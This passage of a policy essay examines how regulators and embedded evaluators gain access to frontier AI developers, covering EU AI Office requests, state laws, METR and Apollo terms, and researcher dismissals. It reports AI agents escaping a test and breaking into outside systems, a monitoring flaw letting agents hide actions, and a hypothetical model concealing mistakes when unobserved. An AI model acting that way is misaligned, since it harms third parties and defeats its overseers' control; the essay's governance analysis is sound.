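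Not every developer got a safety request because, Virkkunen explained, the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests similarly went to companies that hadn't published their data summaries or hadn't answered informal questions. This approach rewards companies for talking, much as Coglianese and colleagues would recommend. But it also makes the developers on the best terms with the Office less likely to have to answer in writing, under threat of a fine for a misleading answer. Little is lost if those developers' informal answers were thorough, but if the answers were merely friendly, the Office sent its requests to the wrong companies.

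It isn't clear how binding these first requests were. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. Euractiv wrote that companies must answer, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for silence. Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In a related procedure for AI systems, recipients don't have to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

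The requests reported in October were about specific security incidents. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. The AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents because it thought the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. These may be the same letters as in August, since Virkkunen described both in much the same words.

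The incidents exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some legal experts think it doesn't cover the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that although the rules don't apply during testing, they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

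Even if the courts accept the official's reading, the Office would gain a clear right to investigate only after something had gone wrong. UK AISI has no legal right of access, but developers regularly let it test models before release. The duty to notify the Commission about a model in development should give the Office some warning, and the emergency power to keep a model off the market would be odd if the Office could never examine the model beforehand. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide how far the Office can test unreleased models.

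### Models restricted to American partners

By 10 September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*, the agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch but waited five months for Mythos, counting from the announcement of the first Mythos model in April.

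TecnoAndroid presents the EU cybersecurity agency's access to Mythos as one of the first uses of the Commission's new powers. The timing fits, because access came about five weeks after the powers began and followed months of unsuccessful talks. But The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access, and nobody has published a formal decision requiring it. Anthropic may have agreed because it expected a demand, or because the American government had by then lifted its export controls on the model. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the correspondence.

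ENISA also received the older model. The public record doesn't show that the agency or the AI Office has obtained Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had kept within the United States when the model launched nine days earlier.

A model that a developer offers only to American partners may not be on the European market, so the Commission's powers might not cover it. American law could also conflict with a demand for access. If an export order like the one Anthropic faced in June were in force when the Commission made its demand, the developer would have to disobey either Washington or the Commission. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover might not be enough to persuade it to disobey Washington.

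### Reporting laws in American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Both apply mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the models that require the most computing power.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
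|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

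California's penalties are small next to the EU's. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, an EU fine of 3 per cent of that would be 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

California also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are valuable because outsiders otherwise learn very little about a model before its release. But the developer writes them, and neither law gives state officials the right to test the model. The officials are like the politicians in Agrell and Gautier's theoretical model, who receive a study but can't tell how accurate it is.

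Both states can penalise a false report, but they first have to discover that it is false. A leak from an employee is one of the few ways they could find out, and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers.

The definition of an incident also limits what the states learn. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July. A monitor with informal access could ask about such an event, though the developer could decline to answer.

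### What a legal right changes

The AI Office is in roughly the same position as the testing body in the earlier numerical example, which published an unwelcome finding once a legal power had made it harder for the developer to end access. OpenAI or Anthropic could stop volunteering information after a harsh report, but the Office could then demand much of it and fine the company for refusing.

Without informal contact, the AI Office would still lose some information. It can't send a letter demanding an engineer's offhand remark about a strange new behaviour, because nobody knows to ask for it. The Office's staff call dialogue their "first tool of choice" and have said that it would continue after August 2026 and might intensify. Staff who rely on friendly calls could start to worry about losing them, as the New York Fed's examiners at Goldman worried about losing early emails.

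Regulators can ask good questions only if their staff understand the models. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. Only one of the five units dealt mainly with AI safety, so presumably far fewer of them could test an advanced model. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without them, the right to demand a model's weights would be hard to use safely.

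Using formal powers is also slower than asking informally, which can take an afternoon. If the Office gives a developer four weeks to answer a request, spends two weeks consulting the board, allows two weeks for the developer to arrange access and then tests for six, the process takes 14 weeks, even if nobody asks for an extension. Anthropic released new models in the Mythos and Fable families in April, June and September 2026, so the findings could easily describe a model the company had already replaced.

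The law doesn't make the Office independent of politicians either. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to adopt AI. Two of the Office's original units promoted AI research and innovation. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Recalling a leading American model could start a trade dispute, so commissioners would have reasons other than safety to hesitate. Articles 90 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, so the public might never learn that one had found grounds for a recall.

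## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

The European Commission can demand the same access to a model that a developer's own employees have. In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave nearly the same access to six researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The researchers moved into Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations. These embedded evaluators can probably see more of a developer than any government tester, but only as long as the developer wants them there.

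### What evaluators learn from being inside

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, describes what such tests miss. A model can do harm while still inside the company, long before customers get it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught the break-in. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

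Suppose a model learns halfway through training to hide its mistakes from the people checking its work, and later training teaches it to hide them only when nobody seems to be looking. The finished model passes its tests. An evaluator with employee-like access could question a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and find the habit there. Monitoring records might show the model hiding mistakes in the company's everyday work. The engineers who ran the training could say whether they had noticed and what they changed in response.

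Staff can also tell outsiders which records exist. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but, according to Reuters, spent six over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. Investigators who knew less about what OpenAI stored might have finished in two days without noticing that data was missing.

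Some faults can't be found from outside a company because customers never use the systems that have them. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to spend three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

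In 2025, Anthropic showed METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the report, but for many of the claims METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. An evaluator who can search the company's systems can check at least some of those answers, which makes such access more useful than documents alone.

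Working inside a developer also gives evaluators more time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models know about dangerous biology, agreed to a five-day pre-release evaluation of GPT-6 Astra and got four working days. A standard that several evaluators have adopted advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Apollo's team at OpenAI will have four months.

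### The bargaining of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to bring outside evaluators into the company. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". OpenAI added a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither company had yet published terms. Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, while it was still working out what that team could see or report.

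On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for outside evaluators, published an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
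- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers can redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only through a process with a time limit.
- Developers can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

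More than 100 people signed at first, and over 200 had signed by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories worked for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI later chose as an assessor. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers stood to gain from better terms. That interest is a reason to check the conditions against experience elsewhere, which supports most of them. The first, for example, resembles the ban on NRC inspectors investing in the nuclear industry.

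The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document and promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. The Accord doesn't specify how these reviews should work, and no law enforces it. A company could therefore satisfy the clause by hiring an accountancy firm to check that staff follow the company's own written procedures, without letting anyone test a model.

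In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in private talks with evaluators on 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges. It cited two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to a rival. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

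Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. One of the sources said that Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October, so the sources and Anthropic may both have described that position correctly, but as it stood a few days apart.

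Anthropic published its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them.

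### Comparing the terms

The table sets METR's arrangement at Anthropic beside two at OpenAI, the summer test of its monitoring system and Apollo's four-month project.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | METR at Anthropic (announced October) | Apollo at OpenAI (announced November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators may see | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed questions and models |
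| Who may redact the public report | OpenAI | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, if the material is confidential |
| May evaluators disclose redactions? | Not on their own | Yes, and they may dispute them | Yes, and they may explain the effect |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |

The developer chose the evaluators in every case. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic looks for qualities including expertise and independence, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

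Anthropic decides which evaluators get better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish, those in the middle don't, and METR alone is in the highest, with employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic has good reason to extend trust gradually, but doing so gives SecureBio a reason to make a good impression with this review. Other evaluators can see what happens to SecureBio, much as regulators in De Chiara and Schwarz's model can see which of their predecessors got jobs.

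METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, including UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so no developer could easily put it out of business. But it does use free computing credit from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR has disclosed that this credit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

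In Gujarat, the factories both picked and paid their auditors, whereas Anthropic picks METR but doesn't pay it. Accenture is a harder case because it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, and the two companies have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. By the forum's first condition, Accenture shouldn't be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is a point in favour of its independence.

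METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the designs because METR may also work for other developers, but it generally tries to share them after an internal review if the need is great enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six researchers also may not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

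Apollo's access is narrower. Its six evaluators will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and OpenAI has agreed to provide material on that question for particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it would make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR has more freedom within its OpenAI project because it can set its own priorities, but only for the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

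Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can remove only material in several categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction went too far. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Apollo's readers will at least know what its evaluators couldn't examine, unlike readers of the fire test report on Celotex's insulation, which left out the added boards.

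Readers can't check a finding when the evidence is redacted, even if the redaction is disclosed. In November, METR published an analysis, separate from the embedded project, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but they would lead Anthropic to cut the same passages, so readers can't tell how much it removed for safety and how much for business.

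That analysis is only a mild test of METR's willingness to displease Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster development may appeal to investors even though it worries people who fear AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how they handle evaluators' conversations with employees. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest people it wants to talk to, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

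OpenAI also controls how Apollo can use what it hears. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the records and publish it if it finds it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to formally confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but can't publish the engineer's statement.

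The rule has a decent purpose, since people misremember things and a published rumour could do unfair damage. OpenAI also can't hide a refusal, and readers may assume the worst. But they won't know what OpenAI refused to confirm, so they can't judge whether it was serious, such as a weekend without monitoring, or trivial.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October, while these talks were going on, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to people.

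Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired said the company had cited their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was the safety concerns he had been raising for months. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

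OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI didn't say publicly what else the researchers had done.

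Both accounts agree that Balesni shared material with outsiders, and the researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details first. OpenAI may have disagreed about what counted as sensitive, or it may have used a minor breach as an excuse to get rid of critics. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the policy and the material. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. It didn't, and it announced plans for two more METR assessments in November.

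The effect on other employees is the same whoever was right. Informal access depends largely on people volunteering information, which they do only if they think it's safe. Wang wrote that the lesson for those still at OpenAI was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

Suppose, for illustration, that ten engineers know about a fault and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If a dismissal makes the engineers nervous and each one's chance of mentioning the fault falls to 5 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 40 per cent. If the evaluator may also speak to only three of the ten, it falls to 14 per cent. The evaluator might not notice that they had become less likely to hear about faults, because the remaining conversations could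 be as friendly as before.

A list of approved employees might make those employees more candid, because they know they are allowed to talk. A clear written rule would do the same for everyone else. Korbak said that OpenAI had given him nothing in writing, so his former colleagues can only guess which conversations are dangerous. Cautious people will therefore avoid more conversations than OpenAI intended.

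### Critics and developers on the same terms

Critics say the autumn's agreements have evaluators working on terms set by the developers they examine. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read Slack, where employees talk. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

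METR and Redwood have provided unusually direct evidence for her point. They said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. This resembles the choice between publishing and keeping access in the earlier numerical example, although they worried about access for evaluators in general, not just their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) nevertheless states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the report. The worry evidently didn't stop METR and Redwood from publishing a report that was damaging to OpenAI.

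Friendships with developers' staff could influence evaluators, as could their access to developers. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The field has a few dozen organisations, so it is hard to find evaluators with the right skills and no such ties.

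Developers reply that they are letting potential competitors' advisers see valuable secrets, though the law doesn't require it. Their security worry is reasonable, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key was only for public models, and as far as METR knew, the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. OpenAI adds that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

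The record gives some support to OpenAI's claim that terms will improve. In the summer, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but published only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. By November, Apollo had the right to explain redactions and to publish two reports of its own.

But secrecy can't explain every restriction. Anthropic has secrets as valuable as OpenAI's, and it still lets its staff talk to METR fairly freely. OpenAI may be more cautious because it had just accused three employees of mishandling information, or Anthropic may be more open because it had already worked with METR on several reviews. Anthropic's example suggests a developer can protect its most important secrets without approving each employee that evaluators meet.

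Anthropic and OpenAI have no legal duty to let evaluators in, so they deserve some credit for doing it, but either could stop. The evaluators' rights in the published terms cover what they may do while they are inside, so even METR's strong publication rights wouldn't help it see a model after Anthropic had asked for its laptops back.

### Which terms a public body could obtain

A public body could get much of what METR has, and some of it on firmer terms. A law can require developers to provide office space, company hardware, checkpoints and monitoring records, just as US rules require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors an office and the same site access as employees. A law could also guarantee private interviews, protect the employees who give them and limit redactions to a short list of categories. Most importantly, the developer would no longer choose the evaluators or decide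 when they leave.

Without such a law, a public body could still ask for METR's publication terms, which include the right to disclose and dispute redactions. Granting that right does little harm to a developer with nothing to hide, and refusing it to a government tester would look odd now that Anthropic has granted it to a nonprofit.

Other terms depend on METR being a small private organisation. It can sign a contract that binds six named people and keeps what they learn from everyone else, including their colleagues. A government body answers to ministers, legislators and courts, and a developer may suspect that its secrets will reach the department that buys its products or the regulator that can fine it. The developer's employees might also hesitate to talk to officials. The US consumer finance regulator stopped sending enforcement lawyers along with its examiners partly because the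 lawyers discouraged people from talking.

A public body would also find it hard to accept the rule that developers discussed in October, which would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another. A private evaluator can comply by taking one client at a time, but a body responsible for every leading developer would need a separate team for each and would lose much of the benefit of comparing developers.

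Export controls can also stop a foreign government's testers from using a model. Under June's export order, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let a British tester in its offices keep using Mythos or Fable, even if it had promised access.

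## Ways to give a public AI body access and independence

METR probably sees more of Anthropic than any government tester does, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. A public body could get similar access and keep its independence by combining several measures that older industries have tried. It would need more than one, because a law requiring developers to grant access wouldn't stop testers from hoping to work for them, and a ban on taking such jobs would address only the testers' independence.

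### A legal power behind informal talks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. The law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They would begin with regular reports and informal advice. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

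If a public body has such a power in reserve, a developer can't easily punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. The developer's voluntary answers should also become more accurate, because officials who doubt them can do their own study, as in Agrell and Gautier's model. Officials still need to know that a model exists before they can ask for it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models, which would help. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission of their most advanced models.

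The evidence for legal access is fairly good, but it doesn't show that legal access is enough. US banks that got more attention from supervisors took less risk without growing more slowly. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American. In nuclear cybersecurity, medical devices and aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in the auditing and could get information on demand. But the paper didn't measure whether any of the systems worked. Japan's nuclear regulator and the New York Fed had legal powers but were slow to use them.

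Supervision is expensive. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. It counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of the same size would total 45 to 120 people. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses $1 million a year as a rough benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. At that rate, the teams would cost $45 million to $120 million a year, but CAISI received only $10 million in fiscal 2026. Stein and colleagues think that a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

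A more serious objection is that compulsion may stop employees from speaking candidly. Those who used to chat with testers might refer every question to a lawyer once a wrong answer could lead to a fine. Experience elsewhere gives this fear some support. Pilots were wary of the FAA's reporting programme until NASA took it over, and the US consumer finance bureau stopped sending enforcement lawyers to examinations partly because the lawyers discouraged people from talking.

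Suppose a developer has 100 safety problems in a year and its staff voluntarily mention 30 of them to officials. A new legal power halves that to 15 but lets officials find 40 per cent of the other 85, which is 34. Officials then know of 49 problems instead of 30. But if they mostly need hints to know what to ask for, they might find only 10 per cent of the other 85 through formal demands. They would then know of roughly 24 problems, fewer than the original 30.

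The power to compel disclosure serves a public body poorly if it doesn't know what to ask for. One remedy is to make standing requests that don't depend on a tip, such as for a list of every time a developer's monitoring failed. Another is to separate the staff who talk to engineers from those who impose fines. Wills also expects companies to volunteer information because doing so can earn them lighter oversight, but an official who rewards openness with leniency may find it hard to stop.

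Wills accepts that supervisors can become too deferential, especially when companies pay much better than regulators. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal matters enough to justify the risks of official discretion.

### Publishing findings, refusals and contacts

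*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that supervision tends to make capture worse, because officials have wide discretion and use much of it in secret. To reduce the secrecy, the law could require a testing body to publish, within 60 days of each test, what it found, which version of the model it had, whether the safeguards were on and what it left out. A developer would gain little by pressing testers to stay silent if the law required them to publish. Testers could still soften their wording, but readers could compare it with the results.

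The body should also publish every refusal of access. Readers can hold a developer's silence against it only if they know there was something to disclose, and an entry such as "model requested in March, refused in April, no reason given" would show them that. Such a record would also have shown whether UK AISI ever asked for Mythos 5.1.

A log of contacts would list who spoke to whom, when and on what subject. The US Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it privately on many of its pending rules to file a summary of what they said. An AI body's log should include calls from ministers' offices and the White House, because a developer that dislikes a draft report may complain to them instead of to the testers.

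Most of the support for these duties comes from formal models, and no study described so far compares monitors that had to publish with monitors that didn't. The cases mainly show what can happen without such duties. BRE's fire test report left out the boards that helped the wall pass, and CAISI stopped publishing, but the public did not learn who had made that decision.

Some findings would help attackers, so the body must wait to publish them until the developer has fixed the flaw. Confidentiality is also one of the main things supervisors offer in return for cooperation, and a developer under no legal duty might stop lending its models if it knew that every result would be published. A log that records only the subject of a conversation would preserve most of that confidentiality. Anthropic already lets METR disclose and dispute its redactions, so at least one developer accepts considerable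 openness. But a strict duty to publish is safest where the body also has a legal right of access.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Taking the choice of auditor away from the firm has the best experimental support of any measure here. In Gujarat, it was part of a package that cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In supply-chain audits, auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. The measure matters less for a government body that tests models with its own staff, but many proposals would leave much of the work to private evaluators.

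Stein and colleagues would divide the work according to the risks involved. Public bodies would take part directly in tests that need inside access to a model or touch on national security. Private firms under public oversight would check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only a customer's access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, fund them through an industry fee and assign an auditor to each audit. It would probably also need its own staff to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the fee is opt-in, so the developers most in need of an audit could stay out.

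*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes requiring companies to buy regulation from private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and audit whether the regulators achieved them. Competition would push the regulators to invent better ways of checking. Clark works for Anthropic, which might itself be regulated under such a system.

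In this market the company picks its own regulator, much as Gujarat's factories picked their auditors. Government audits can correct for that where failures are common enough to count. They would work badly for catastrophes, because a careless regulator could have as clean a record as a careful one for years. To tell the two apart, the government would have to test some models itself, so it would still need its own access and expertise.

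Ball also wants competing private bodies, but developers would join voluntarily in return for protection from lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Developers would have a reason to choose the body with the easiest terms, and Ball includes safeguards against the race to the bottom this could cause.

Assignment by a neutral party is difficult in AI because there are few evaluators to assign. A clearinghouse might have only two teams able to study a model's inner workings, one of which has just worked for the developer. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies. Until that pool grows, the clearinghouse could at least publish each evaluator's ties and choose the one with the least conflict of interest.

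### Rotation and later jobs

Most of the evidence favours rotating inspectors, though some of the effects are small and nobody has randomly rotated real inspectors. Recalls of medical devices became more likely with each return visit by the same investigator. In a laboratory bribery game, changing who was paired with whom cut harmful decisions by two-thirds. The evidence on whether officials favour future employers is more mixed. Patent examiners did, but studies of bank regulators found little sign of it.

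*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists Wills's remedies, which include reassigning supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised.

Rotating staff between developers wastes scarce expertise, and this is a strong objection in AI. Much of what a good tester knows about one developer is useless at the next, and the tester's replacement has to learn it from scratch. In Japan, frequent rotation helped to keep nuclear regulators less expert than the engineers they oversaw.

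Staggering the moves would preserve much of this knowledge. If each developer has a team of three testers and one moves on each year, everyone stays for three years and each team always has testers in their first, second and third years. Testers who move can also compare how two developers handle the same problem. Horizontal examinations, also on Wills's list, offer a similar benefit because supervisors study one question across all companies.

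This needs at least nine testers for three developers. A smaller body could leave its people in place and borrow a reviewer from another country's institute for a few weeks each year.

Limits on later jobs conflict with how the American centre hopes to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. People on short tours will usually go back to the industry, and a long ban on working there would put many of them off. Rotating testers among developers makes this worse, because those who had covered every leading developer would be barred from all of them. A fairer rule might bar testers only from developers they had assessed in their last two years, and provide pay while they wait.

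### Whistleblowers and public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) starts from an awkward fact about regulation. The repeated, flexible dealings that let a regulator and a firm cooperate also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to add a public-interest group as a third party, with three rights:

- It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
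- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
- It can take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator.

A firm that wins over the regulator still has to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite expected firms to try, so they wanted groups to compete for the role. A more independent group could then replace a captured one. They also recognised that a zealous group could wreck cooperation that served the public.

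In AI, the group could ask why testers had dropped a finding and would be present when a developer said a problem was minor. This may be one of the few measures that work against cultural capture, because testers would have someone other than the developer's engineers to impress.

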